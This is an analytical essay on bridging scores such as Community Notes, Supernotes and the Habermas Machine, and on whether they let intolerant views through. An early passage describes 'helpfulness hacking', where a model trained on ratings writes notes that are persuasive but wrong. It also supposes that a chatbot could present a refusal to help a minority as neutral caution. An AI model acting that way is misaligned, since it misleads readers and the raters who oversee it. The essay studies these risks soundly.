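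1. A language model researches a misleading post and drafts notes about it.
2. A reward model, which has learned from past ratings, predicts how different types of raters would judge each draft.
3. The Community Notes formula combines these predictions into an expected note intercept.
4. Training adjusts the language model to make drafts with high expected intercepts more likely.
5. Human raters judge the finished notes and alone determine which ones appear. Their ratings then provide material for further training.

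The third step differs most from ordinary training. For example, suppose 80% of the raters are at +1 on the line of disagreement and 20% at −1, with the baseline μ at 0.2 as before. The reward model predicts the following approval rates for two drafts.

| Draft | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | All raters | Expected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.35 |
| Even-handed | 70% | 60% | 68% | 0.45 |

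Rewarding average approval would train the model to write like the first draft, while rewarding the intercept would train it to write like the second. Because the reward model predicts individual ratings before combining them, a developer could also replace the intercept with another formula, such as the lower of the two approval rates.

The most serious risk that Li and colleagues identify is probably what they call "helpfulness hacking". Ratings don't perfectly track accuracy, so a model trained to get high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive, seemingly neutral and wrong. More capable models could make this worse by assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim. As one remedy, the paper suggests having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, so that raters see its weaknesses before judging it.

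A similar problem could arise with illiberal preferences if a developer used such a reward to train a general chatbot. The model might learn to present its refusal to help the minority as neutral caution about planning law. Raters in both groups might approve of that answer, including some who would have rejected an open refusal.

Another risk is that a model could settle on a single "optimally inoffensive" style that nobody dislikes, which might also crowd out more expressive human writers. Li and colleagues suggest giving some reward for novel wording or unusual approaches, although this would mean accepting some drafts with lower expected intercepts. They also worry that volunteers will lose interest if AI writes most of the notes, and that the volume of notes will overwhelm raters. These two problems could make each other worse, because the method depends on a steady supply of ratings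 from people who disagree.

Extending the method beyond Community Notes would require new data. Community Notes has millions of public ratings, and enough raters have rated the same notes to place them on a single scale of viewpoints. Ordinary AI training often uses comparisons from a small group of paid labellers, who may not represent the relevant camps.

### Selecting among drafts

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write many drafts and use a score to pick one. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) did this for Community Notes in *Supernotes*. They found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had a note with enough support to appear. They suspected that many of these notes were slanted or left out necessary context, so they built a system to combine several notes into one.

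GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 100 drafts for each post from different selections of the existing notes. A second model then simulated a jury by predicting whether each rater in a random sample of real Community Notes raters would find a draft helpful, based on the text and the rater's leniency and polarity factor. The Community Notes formula turned these predictions into an intercept for each draft, and the draft with the highest became the Supernote.

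The jury model learned from a dataset of 2.1 million public ratings. The system drew each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. Recording the most likely rating would have counted a juror with a 55% chance of approving as a certain supporter, making the scores too high. Drawing ratings at random cut the average error in the intercepts from 0.16 to 0.09. For 70% of the posts held back from training, the jury identified the note that real raters had scored highest, about twice the rate of guessing.

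However, each simulated juror consists of only two numbers, so the jury can't represent how members of a religious minority would react to a draft unless their reaction follows the main line of disagreement.

The system also judged content directly. It discarded drafts that a language model considered biased or speculative, and drafts that were too long or added new links. Fewer than 2% failed for being argumentative or unclear, so this filter probably had little effect on the results. Still, the designers evidently did not want to rely on the bridging score alone.

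De and colleagues then asked 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. When the researchers applied the Community Notes formula to the participants' ratings, Supernotes scored an average of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes.

This is a real improvement, but the score is still below the 0.40 that a note needs to appear on X. The researchers included only posts for which the jury predicted that the Supernote would score above 0.40 and beat the best existing note, so the result is also lower than predicted. This may be partly because paid survey participants judge notes differently from volunteers on X, but picking the highest of 100 predictions also tends to favour drafts that the jury overrates. Reinforcement learning would select for such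 drafts much more strongly, which makes the worry about helpfulness hacking more credible.

In a follow-up, 20 people compared Supernotes with random drafts from the same system and preferred the Supernotes 61.5% of the time, so selection helped. But the study did not compare the bridging formula with a plain average of the jury's ratings, which might have picked equally popular drafts.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine also predicts what people will think of each draft, but it does not use a bridging score in the strict sense. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on questions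 such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and combined the predictions to choose which to show. Members then ranked these statements and criticized the winner, and the machine used their criticisms to write revised versions.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later analysis of the system, names the Schulze method as a way of combining the rankings. This voting rule prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. The rule takes no account of which members usually disagree. If three people in a group of five rank the same statement first, that statement wins regardless of how the other two rank it.

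Minorities did better in practice than this might suggest. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave minorities more than their proportional weight. It also notes that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices further. A predecessor of the machine was tested with a formula that considered only the most dissenting participant, much as Remesh's score considers only the least favourable group.

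To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues trained one randomly selected member of each of 75 groups to write statements and offered bonuses for good ones. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Participants in other groups preferred the revised statements to the originals about two thirds of the time. Groups also ended up less divided, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. However, the researchers had vetted the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, so the experiments are weak evidence of how the machine would treat openly illiberal views.

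### What is in use

X uses a bridging score on AI writing, but only to judge finished notes. In late 2025 it began to accept notes from automated accounts, and human volunteers rate these notes like any others. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, or 7.4% of the total.

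| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes that appeared on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of political notes that appeared | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Share found helpful, among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings spent for each note that appeared | 304 | 908 |
| "Not helpful" ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% |

AI notes were more likely than human notes to appear in every main topic category, including war and politics, where agreement is presumably hardest to reach. Raters who disliked AI notes were less likely to complain of bias, argument or speculation than raters who disliked human notes. The most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary, for example because they fact-checked a joke.

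The comparison is imperfect because writers choose which posts to address. Many human notes warn about cryptocurrency scams, a subject that AI accounts mostly avoid, and the AI accounts can only submit notes on posts that they label misleading. The study also measured approval rather than accuracy, so some of the successful notes may have been persuasive but wrong. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that AI can write for readers on both sides, at least when correcting a factual claim.

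This doesn't show that anyone trained these writers on a bridging score. The R Street Institute could not determine who runs most of the accounts or which models they use. A model that cites good sources and avoids partisan language might do well without training on Community Notes ratings. One developer who described his methods publicly improved his writer by adding a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

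We can't tell from the other projects whether any leading AI company was training its released models on a bridging score in late 2026. Anthropic used the public constitution for two small research models, while its commercial model, Claude, then used a constitution curated by employees. Supernotes and the Habermas Machine were research experiments, and reinforcement learning from community feedback was proposed for writing notes, not for training a general chatbot.

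## Which intolerant views does a bridging score stop, and which does it let through?

Anyone who uses a bridging score instead of classification is counting on intolerant demands to score badly. Many will, but the score depends on how widely the camps share a view, not on how much harm it would do. If both camps support a restriction on a minority, it can easily outscore a protection that only one camp supports.

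In an invented town of 100 people, 45 belong to camp A, 45 to camp B, and ten to a religious minority. The ten vote much like camp A on most questions, so the software groups them with it, making camps of 55 and 45. Everyone votes on four statements, including one to ban the minority's religious dress and one to repair the roads. None of the ten supports the ban, and nine support the repairs.

| Statement | Camp A with the minority (55) | Camp B (45) | All 100 | Minimum | Product |
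|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the minority the vote | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantee the minority the vote | 55 | 5 | 60 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Bar the minority's religious dress from public jobs | 35 | 38 | 73 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Repair the roads | 50 | 40 | 90 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Bridging deals well with the proposal to deny the minority the vote. Nearly nine in ten members of camp B support the proposal, but nobody in camp A does, so it scores zero. If camp B outnumbered camp A by twenty to one, the proposal would easily win a majority vote but still score zero.

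The guarantee of the vote fails although 60 people support it, while the dress ban, aimed at the same ten people, comes second only to road repairs. Moving the cut-off can't fix this, because any cut-off low enough to admit the guarantee also admits the ban. The Community Notes formula also favours the ban. With the camps at the two ends of its line and the baseline μ at 0.2, as before, it gives the guarantee a note intercept of 0.36 and the ban 0.54, so only the ban reaches the 0.40 needed for publication.

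### Opposite demands, equal treatment

Denying and guaranteeing the vote are opposites, and in the town everyone who approves of one disapproves of the other. Blair and colleagues expect a rational voter to behave this way whenever a statement is replaced by its negation. If a proposal's approval rates in the two camps are a and b, its opposite then gets 1 − a and 1 − b. The minimum scores of the two add up to

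min(a, b) + [1 − max(a, b)] = 1 − |a − b|

so the further apart the camps are, the lower the two scores must be. The gap over the vote is 0.89, which leaves 0.11 for the two statements to share.

This calculation does not depend on which statement protects people. If the 55 wanted to take the vote away and five members of camp B agreed, denying the vote would score 0.11 and guaranteeing it would score zero. The more elaborate scores that Blair and colleagues propose behave similarly. If a statement's approvers and disapprovers swap places, every other statement keeps its score, so the dress ban would score the same whether the ballot included a statement guaranteeing the vote or one denying it.

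People who distrust classification value bridging for this even-handedness, but it is also the basis of a serious objection. In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, a response to an early version of Ovadya's proposal, Clyde (2022) argued that nudging citizens towards consensus may interfere with processes a democracy needs, and that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward." He worried, for example, that climate advocates would have to soften bad news. They may at least be able to present the same facts in a way that more people accept, but it is harder to soften a demand for the vote without giving part of it up.

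### Who gains when nothing passes

If neither statement about the vote passes, the town keeps its existing rule, so the ten can vote only if they already could. The ratings are the same in either case, so requiring agreement between camps favours whoever the existing rules favour.

Northern Ireland's Assembly is a real example. Its two main camps are nationalists, who generally want a united Ireland, and unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 called for arrangements to "ensure key decisions are taken on a cross-community basis", according to The Conversation. One such arrangement is the petition of concern. Once members lodge one, a proposal needs 60% of all votes cast, including at least 40% of the nationalists and 40% of the unionists voting, according to DW's *Northern Ireland votes in favor of same-sex marriage but decision vetoed* (2015).

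On 2 November 2015 the Northern Ireland Assembly voted on a motion calling on the government to table legislation for same-sex marriage (*Minutes of Proceedings*, 2015). BuzzFeed News' *Northern Ireland Blocks Same-Sex Marriage For The Fifth Time* (2015) reports that 41 nationalists, four unionists and eight others voted in favour, while 51 unionists and one other member voted against. The motion had a majority of 53 to 52 but failed because the Democratic Unionist Party had lodged a petition of concern.

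All the nationalists who voted supported the motion, but only 7% of the unionists did, so the minimum score would have been 0.07, lower than the 0.11 for guaranteeing the vote in the invented town. The motion also missed the 60% requirement, so the need for support from both camps was not the only obstacle. The International Bar Association's *Northern Ireland* lists four earlier votes that supporters lost by simple majority, from 45–50 in October 2012 to 47–49 in April 2015, so the petition did not cause those defeats.

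Still, when supporters had a majority, the petition kept the old law in place. Patrick Corrigan of Amnesty International complained to Channel 4 that opponents were abusing a safeguard for minorities to hold back a minority's rights. The rule required consent from camps divided over which state Northern Ireland should belong to, and same-sex couples were not one of those camps. They could not marry there until 2020, after the UK Parliament changed the law.

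If same-sex marriage had already been legal, though, the petition of concern would have protected it, because a motion to abolish it would presumably have won almost no nationalist votes, however many unionists supported it. Two-camp rules therefore help a minority keep the rights it already has but make it harder to gain new ones.

Bridging can also leave existing defaults in place when developers use it to choose an AI system's principles. In the public constitution that Anthropic tested, rival statements about the common good and individual liberty both failed to bridge the two groups. The constitution took neither side, so the model's handling of such conflicts presumably depended on its other principles and its earlier training.

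### When both camps share a prejudice

The dress ban passes because most of camp B and 35 of camp A's original 45 members support it. The ten people it targets all object, but they make up only 18% of the camp the software put them in, so their objections alone can't lower that camp's approval below 82%.

Aviv Ovadya and King's College London researcher Luke Thorburn, both proponents of bridging, concede that it may be "too neutral a goal", because some people on the left and right probably share a prejudice against the same disadvantaged minority. They conclude that a system may need extra limits on the kinds of agreement it promotes. In a Nieman Lab article, they also ask whether bridging might amplify mainstream views at the expense of minority ones.

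Opinion polls suggest that a bridging score could let some intolerant views through because they have support on both the left and the right. In spring 2010 the Pew Research Center asked people in five countries about a law that would forbid Muslim women to wear full veils, which leave only the eyes visible, in hospitals, schools and other public places. The law was supported by 82% of respondents in France, 71% in Germany, 62% in Britain and 59% in Spain. In France, 87% of those on the right and 75% of those on the left supported it. In Spain, 59% on the right and 57% on the left did.

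If the camps were left and right, the ban's minimum score would be 0.75 in France and 0.57 in Spain. The French score is higher than the score of the invented dress ban. Britain and Germany also had majorities for the ban across the political spectrum, so a rule requiring support from half of each camp would have let it through in all four European countries.

The proposed law would have restricted one religious group, and its broad support would have raised its bridging score. These figures do not prove that the supporters were prejudiced, because the poll did not separate people who simply dislike Muslims from those who may have worried about security or believed that men force women to wear the veil.

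The Angus Reid Institute's *Religious symbols in the workplace* covered nine religious symbols and found that only three were acceptable to more than half of Quebecers: the crucifix, the star of David and the nun's habit. The hijab and the Sikh turban were not. Some Quebecers must therefore accept a nun's head covering but object to a Muslim's or a Sikh's, which is hard to explain by a wish for the state to be neutral between religions. The difference could reflect familiarity as much as hostility, but people whose religious clothes are unfamiliar would lose out either way.

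In the Canadian survey, views of a ban on public employees' religious symbols also depended heavily on party, with past Conservative voters mostly in favour. A score based on parties might therefore stop such a proposal in Canada, even though it would have promoted a very similar one in France.

Opposing camps can also agree on tolerant views. Mosaic's *A New Poll Shows Americans Welcome Public Displays of Religion* (2022) reports that 96% of Republicans and 92% of Democrats were comfortable with people wearing religious symbols or attire, so a statement to that effect would have a minimum score of 0.92. In Pew's 2010 survey, only 28% of Americans supported banning the full veil, with no significant difference between left and right, so bridging would have rejected the ban there and promoted opposition to it.

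The American results are encouraging for bridging, though the figures above 90% probably overstate how tolerant people would be in a particular case. A general question about religious attire may make people think of crosses, and more than a quarter of Americans were willing to ban one specific garment twelve years earlier. A minority that depends on bridging is safest where its neighbours in both camps already accept it.

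### Giving the minority its own camp

One obvious remedy is to score the minority separately, which gives the town three camps of 45, 45 and ten people. The dress ban has the support of 78% of camp A, 84% of camp B and none of the minority. Its minimum and product both fall to zero, so ten people can stop a measure that 73 of their neighbours want. Road repairs still have a minimum of 0.89.

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe how more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used Remesh to write joint statements between April and July 2024. The organisers treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third group, alongside Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They thought that recognising only two sides might marginalise these citizens, who may not fully identify with either. Because the score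 was the minimum across the groups, each group had equal weight, regardless of how many of its members took part.

The process produced five demands to world leaders, including a ceasefire and the release of all hostages, and each had at least 90% agreement in every group. The participants were all peacebuilders, so the result is weak evidence of how often the wider populations would agree. But it does show that some proposals can still pass when a smaller group is counted as a separate camp.

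But a third camp cannot raise the score of the proposal to guarantee the vote. Camp B's approval is still 11%, so the minimum is still 0.11. Splitting a camp can never raise the minimum, because the old camp's approval rate is an average of the new camps' rates, so at least one new rate is no higher than the old one. Splitting a camp can't raise the product either. Recognizing more groups gives them more power to block harmful proposals without helping them pass protective ones.

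A bridging score can also block harmless proposals. Konya and colleagues found that when they scored many groups at once, by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side, a low predicted approval rate in one group could eliminate a statement that bridged the main divide. That prediction might be wrong, since the software estimates most votes from a small sample. They therefore let a statement advance to the drafting stage if it did well on either the minimum approval rate across groups or a version of the Community Notes formula.

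The second route brings back some of the danger that the third camp removed. In the invented town, the dress ban has fairly similar support in camps A and B, so the Community Notes formula might well let it through again. The Israeli-Palestinian process had a further safeguard. Representatives of each side reviewed the draft statements, then all participants voted on them, and the results were again reported for the least favourable group.

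Software that finds camps by itself may not give a minority its own camp. In Austria, for example, when a coalition of conservatives, social democrats and liberals pushed a ban on the hijab in schools, a snap poll published by Georgetown University's Bridge Initiative found that Muslim women broadly rejected it. Yet most of the women polled supported the Social Democrats, and only 1% each supported the conservatives and the liberals. A snap poll is weak evidence about Muslim women in general. But if these women also vote like other social democrats on most issues, a clustering program would probably put them in the same camp, just as the software in the invented example put the ten with camp A.

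The averaging method of Blair and colleagues would help only slightly, because it gives every division equal weight. The ten's objection would make much difference only if the ballot had many statements that separate them from everyone else. People would have to decide for themselves whether to give the minority a camp outright, because the formula doesn't determine that.

### Are the alternatives any better?

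Defenders of bridging can reply that majority rule would also pass the dress ban, with 73 votes out of 100. If a bridging rule requires approval from more than half of every camp, any proposal it passes also has the approval of more than half of the whole population. Such a rule would therefore stop every intolerant proposal that majority rule would stop, and some that majority rule would let through.

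This is a good answer to the shared-prejudice objection, but whether it holds depends on the formula. The Community Notes intercept gives the two camps about equal weight whatever their size, so it can let through a proposal that most people don't support. Suppose 20 members of an 80-person camp support a proposal, along with all 20 members of the other camp. Only 40% of people approve, but the average of the two camps' approval rates is 62.5%, which gives an intercept of about 0.43, above the threshold.

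The reply also doesn't help with the guarantee of the vote, which would pass under majority rule but not under bridging. A minority that already has equal rights should probably prefer a rule that requires both camps to agree before anything changes. A minority still seeking equal rights would do better under majority rule if it has majority support.

The case for bridging is stronger on social media, where the usual alternative is engagement-based ranking. Ovadya cites evidence that attacks on an out-group increase engagement, so a post calling for the minority to lose the vote might do very well. Bridging would put it at the bottom unless camp A came to like it too. A chronological feed would not solve the problem, because it favours whoever posts most. Ovadya also argues that engagement-based ranking has no better claim than bridging to be the starting point, and that requiring democratic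 approval before replacing it would benefit the status quo.

Bridging may, however, be no better than engagement-based ranking at stopping a joke about the minority that both camps enjoy. It could be worse if the joke is too mild to provoke much engagement but pleasant enough to win approval from both sides. A classifier might catch the joke, and a rights floor could stop the dress ban, but someone would first have to decide what counts as intolerant.

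## Does bridging avoid judging what counts as intolerant?

Companies that run bridging systems say they leave such decisions to their users. "X doesn't choose what shows up, the people do," according to X's *Introduction* to Community Notes. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page about the version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, likewise says the community decides what gets written and how it is rated. This is largely true of individual notes, but each company chose whose disagreement matters, who may rate, what raters may submit and what question they answer. Choices like these can decide whether an intolerant view succeeds.

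### Judging a view or choosing a procedure

The chatbot company could judge the rule against helping the religious minority by its content, decide that it is illiberal and delete it. Or the company could announce, before anyone proposed a rule, that every rule needs approval from more than half of each camp. The hostile rule would then fail because only 15% of the second camp approves of it, and nobody at the company would need an opinion about it. Any other rule that either camp disliked would fail too.

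The company could also misuse this procedure by waiting for the votes, calculating the results under several divisions of the voters and adopting one under which the hostile rule loses. The program still wouldn't mention religion, but the company would have rejected the rule for its content, and less openly than by deleting it. Real designers are usually somewhere between these two cases. They haven't seen the ballot, but they often know enough about their users to guess who will gain from a given procedure.

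The claim of neutrality is still partly right. Calculating a bridging score doesn't involve judging whether a statement is intolerant. Meta told its Oversight Board, which independently reviews its content decisions, that its algorithm, like X's, uses only ratings, not whom contributors follow or what they like. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can check that it applied the same formula to everyone. A voter whose proposal fails learns that the other camp didn't approve, not that the company considers his view unworthy of a vote. Bridging also requires only a few general design choices, whereas a classifier needs a separate judgment about every item. This is probably its largest advantage, because a general rule is harder to bend against one person or proposal.

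It is also harder to tell whether a bridging rule is working. X's evidence that its notes are good includes ratings from professional reviewers, who scored most of the notes highly for accuracy. These reviewers judged the notes' content, which the bridging score doesn't assess. A company that wanted to know whether bridging holds back intolerance would also need reviewers, and would have to tell them what to count as intolerant.

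### Which divide to bridge

In the invented town, the software found two political camps of 55 and 45 people, with all ten members of the minority in the larger one. A designer could instead have divided the same 100 people by which of two football clubs they support, giving two groups of 50 with the same mix of opinions, or separated the minority from the other 90 people. The table shows each statement's minimum score under the three divisions, with every vote unchanged.

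| Statement | Political camps | Football clubs | Minority and everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the minority the vote | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Guarantee the minority the vote | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Bar the minority's religious dress from public jobs | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Repair the roads | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Dividing people by something irrelevant turns bridging into a plain count of approval. In this town, that saves the guarantee of the vote, because 60 people support it, but it also helps the dress ban. Treating the minority as one group and everyone else as the other gives the ten people in the minority what they want on every proposal. Adding them as a third camp would help them less, because camp B could still block the guarantee.

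Calculating these columns did not require reading any of the statements. But anyone who knew the town could have predicted the last column, and a designer who chose it would have decided that the minority's consent matters more than agreement between the political camps. That decision may well be right, but it is still a judgment about who needs protection and from whom.

### Who rates

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) reports that contributors to Community Notes on X must have been on the platform for six months, have a verified phone number and have no record of breaking its rules. Meta has similar conditions, plus a minimum age of 18, and excludes people who have repeatedly broken its content policies. Someone who keeps posting abuse about a minority may therefore never get to rate notes about that minority. This probably makes the ratings more tolerant, but only because the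 company has already judged that person's posts.

Other conditions can work against minorities. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that groups with poor internet access, or with reason to fear retaliation, may be missing from the pool. If the ten minority members dropped out of the invented town's vote, the dress ban's minimum would rise from 0.64 to 0.78 without anyone changing their mind. Language can also exclude people. In September 2026 Meta was recruiting contributors for tests in 16 Latin American countries, but the feature worked in only six languages, none of them indigenous to the region.

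Contributors also choose which notes to rate, which lets organised groups pick their targets. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy from an account called Shadow of Ezra. A note refuting it reached "helpful" status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other.

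A platform could partly counter self-selection by also asking randomly chosen contributors to rate some notes and calculating a second intercept from their ratings alone. Suppose it withheld a note that would otherwise appear whenever three conditions held:

- it has at least eight ratings from the random sample;
- the sampled intercept is 0.3 or lower;
- the sampled intercept is more than 0.15 below the ordinary one.

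Under this rule, a note with an ordinary intercept of 0.42 and a sampled one of 0.25 stays hidden. If the sampled intercept is 0.29, the note appears, because the gap is only 0.13. The check therefore catches clear cases and lets doubtful ones through. It can also only hide notes, so it could stop a note that an organised group had pushed up but could not restore one that a group had voted down, such as the Kennedy note.

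This check could help or hurt a minority. It would probably stop a hostile note that got its score from a recruited crowd. But suppose a post presents a common prayer as a threat, and a note explains what the words mean. The people who seek out that note may be the ones who know the prayer, on both sides of politics, while randomly chosen contributors may find the explanation hard to believe. If a tenth of the contributors belong to the minority, a random sample of eight has a 43% chance of including none of them. The platform has to decide whether the people who chose to rate a note are better informed or just more partisan, and under this rule it takes a large gap to mean partisanship.

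### What people may submit

A note on Meta's platforms must include a link to a source. This makes it harder to publish a bare slur, but it also favours groups whose side of the story newspapers have covered. Members of a minority that the press ignores or vilifies may have nothing to cite.

Both companies also have content rules for notes. X says its staff cannot edit notes, but anyone can report a note for breaking X's rules, and contributors who break them can lose access. Meta removes notes that break its Community Standards, which forbid bullying and harassment among other things. Meta could therefore remove a hostile note for what it said even if both camps had approved it. In Collective Constitutional AI, moderators similarly removed hateful statements before the vote.

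Meta also judges some of the posts for which users request notes. If a classifier predicts that a post breaks the Community Standards, Meta shows the request to fewer contributors while the post awaits human review. The Oversight Board worries that this may make the posts most in need of context less likely to get it.

These rules are sensible, but they make it hard to tell how much of the tolerance in a published set of notes comes from bridging and how much from ordinary moderation.

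### What raters are asked

People can rate a note helpful without agreeing with the side it benefits. For example, if someone posts that the minority's festival forced the town hospital to close, a note might link to evidence that the hospital stayed open. A supporter of the dress ban could rate this note helpful and still support the ban. Asking about helpfulness therefore lets people hostile to the minority endorse a correction that protects it, which they might not do if asked about the minority itself.

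Asking raters whether a note is helpful can also lead them to endorse an accurate note that does harm. If a post reports a burglary and a note correctly adds that the suspect belongs to a minority, raters in both camps may well find the note helpful. They might react differently if asked whether it does harm. X used to ask volunteers whether a post itself could do "considerable harm" or "little harm", but dropped the question in 2024, according to Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity. A company can ask about harm in notes or posts without defining it, but still has to decide whether to ask.

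Asking raters whether a note is "helpful" is also a choice. The Oversight Board points out that people in different countries may use the "helpful" button differently, and that a translation of the word may have other connotations. On Meta's platforms, raters can select reasons for their verdict from a list, including whether a note uses neutral or unbiased language. This invites them to judge a note's tone, as a classifier might, but by their own standards.

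A company choosing rules for a chatbot would have even more freedom, because it could ask voters whether they like a rule, whether they could live with it, or whether it is fair to everyone it affects. A voter might like the rule against helping the minority and still admit that it is unfair. The fairness question would probably lower the hostile rule's score the most, but it would do so by having voters classify the rules.

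### The threshold and the weights

In the invented town, the Community Notes threshold of 0.40 admits the dress ban but not the guarantee of the vote. Lowering it to 0.35 would admit both, and raising it to 0.55 would admit neither. X didn't choose 0.40 with this town in mind, but a designer who had seen the scores would know that choosing a threshold meant choosing among these three results.

A high threshold also leaves false claims about minorities unanswered. The Oversight Board cites Meta's figure that only about 6% of its notes are published, and a study of X which found that users never saw the note on 74% of misleading posts for which an accurate one had been proposed. It also describes five prominent accounts that spread false information during Britain's 2024 riots, when crowds attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. These accounts published 1,060 posts at the height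 of the riots, and only one received a note. The threshold was probably not the only reason, since someone has to write a note first and ratings take time to arrive. But a designer who raises the threshold to keep out hostile notes will probably also lose some corrections of hostile posts.

The weight given to each rater can reinforce whatever the system already publishes. Goyal and colleagues observe that the standard model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for viewpoint. But the 2022 version ignored raters who matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Both camps might share a prejudice against a minority, so that notes hostile to it keep getting approved. A member of that minority who rejected all of these notes, but agreed with every other verdict, would then be ignored if the notes made up more than 34% of her early ratings. If the approved notes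 mostly corrected slurs against the minority, the rule would instead exclude bigoted raters who rejected them.

A designer could instead reward raters for judging consistently, whether or not they agree with the result. That would keep the woman's ratings, but also those of a consistent bigot. Neither rule refers to the minority, and which one is better for the minority depends on what the other raters already think of that group.

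### Should some divides be left alone?

All of these choices assume that the divide is worth bridging. Some people reject that assumption when one side does not respect human rights. They would argue that if 40 people want to take away ten others' right to vote, the approval of those 40 is no sign of quality, and a system that requires it gives them a veto over other people's equality.

Kreiss and McGregor (2023) make a related argument about research on polarization in *A review and provocation*. They argue that movements for equality often polarize a society because they threaten the power and status of dominant groups. Their examples are Reconstruction after the American Civil War, the civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter, which all met a backlash and, in their view, all moved the United States towards a multiracial democracy. They refuse to "sacrifice equality and justice on the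 altar of social cohesion" and want platforms to aim for democracy instead of less polarization. CITAP's *A Review and Provocation*, a summary from their research centre at the University of North Carolina, argues that Black Lives Matter and Stop the Steal are not equally good for democracy, because the first calls for greater equality and the second sought to overturn an election.

The argument has force against bridging, because a score that compares the supporters of two such movements treats approval from either side as equally valuable. It is less clear how a designer should act on it. The obvious way is to stop counting the side that rejects equality. In the invented town, this would mean removing camp B, where 40 of 45 people want to deny the minority the vote. The guarantee of the vote would then have unanimous support. But this crude measure would also exclude the five members of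 camp B who support the guarantee, and everyone in the camp would lose their say on the roads. It also would not stop the dress ban, which 35 of the remaining 55 people support.

Removing only the individuals who voted for the statement about denying the vote would be fairer to the five, but someone would have to choose that statement as the test of who counts. That choice is classification, even if the designer makes it only once. Excluding people for misconduct, such as threats or harassment, seems more neutral, but it would not exclude a polite person who wants to disenfranchise his neighbours. A company that treats the demand itself as harassment is judging content again.

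Looking at power instead of opinions is more promising. Kreiss and McGregor want scholars to examine groups' positions in society before considering the distance between them. A designer could apply this idea without reading any statements, by using statistics on income, political office or imprisonment to give more weight to the least powerful groups. However, the designer would still have to decide which inequalities matter. Some persecuted minorities are richer than their persecutors, as ethnic Chinese communities in parts of Southeast Asia have sometimes been, so weighting by income alone could favor the persecutors.

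It seems that a designer can act on the argument without labelling every illiberal statement, but must still judge the sides. Kreiss and McGregor would hardly see this as an objection, since they think researchers and platforms have avoided that judgment for too long. It is a problem mainly for people who chose bridging to avoid making that judgment.

### Leaving the choice to data or to citizens

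A designer can let an algorithm infer the divide from people's ratings, as Community Notes does. This prevents the company from simply naming two groups it would like to see agree. But the algorithm can detect only the disagreements that people express in their ratings. A technical expert gave the Oversight Board the example of a country divided between liberals and conservatives, where contributors nevertheless rate notes according to whether the post contains memes or supports a particular soccer star. The algorithm would learn one of those divides instead of the political one, because it explains the ratings best.

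The platform influences the result by choosing which posts raters see. Meta ranks posts in its rating feed by how recent they are and how many people have viewed them, without regard to subject, so a week of celebrity gossip will provide little information about religious conflict. The platform also decides how many divides the model accounts for. X's model mainly uses one line of disagreement, and experts told the Board that nothing technical prevents it from using several. The Board was particularly concerned about places where politics, religion, language and caste overlap. It cites evidence from South Asian organisations that majorities dominate some notes in India, though it admits that the evidence is limited.

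The Board advises Meta to test the algorithm in each country and consult experts on whether it captures the divisions that matter, and Meta should probably do so. But an expert can't answer that question from the ratings alone. An expert who reports that the algorithm has identified a division over football when it should have identified one over religion is judging which divisions matter, and the data were supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

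Ovadya proposes that citizens' assemblies decide what a ranking system should reward. He argues that neither platforms nor politicians can be trusted with this decision, because both could use control over attention to protect their own power. In a citizens' assembly, a representative sample of the people affected hears from experts and interested groups before deciding. South Korea has used such a body for nuclear policy and France for climate policy. Ovadya accepts that an assembly might reject bridging altogether.

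An assembly would have a better claim to choose which divides to bridge than a company worried about its customers, but its members would still be judging which divides matter. They would also need a voting rule. If a simple majority decides, the majority chooses the divide that is supposed to restrain it. If the decision has to bridge a divide, someone must choose that divide first.

Suppose the whole invented town met as an assembly and the organisers showed everyone the table of minimum scores. The 73 supporters of the dress ban would have a reason to favour dividing the town by political camp or football club over the division that protects the ten. Holding the vote before anyone had submitted a statement would make it harder to vote for a particular result, but members would know less about whom their choice might hurt.

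## Does agreement across camps justify the result?

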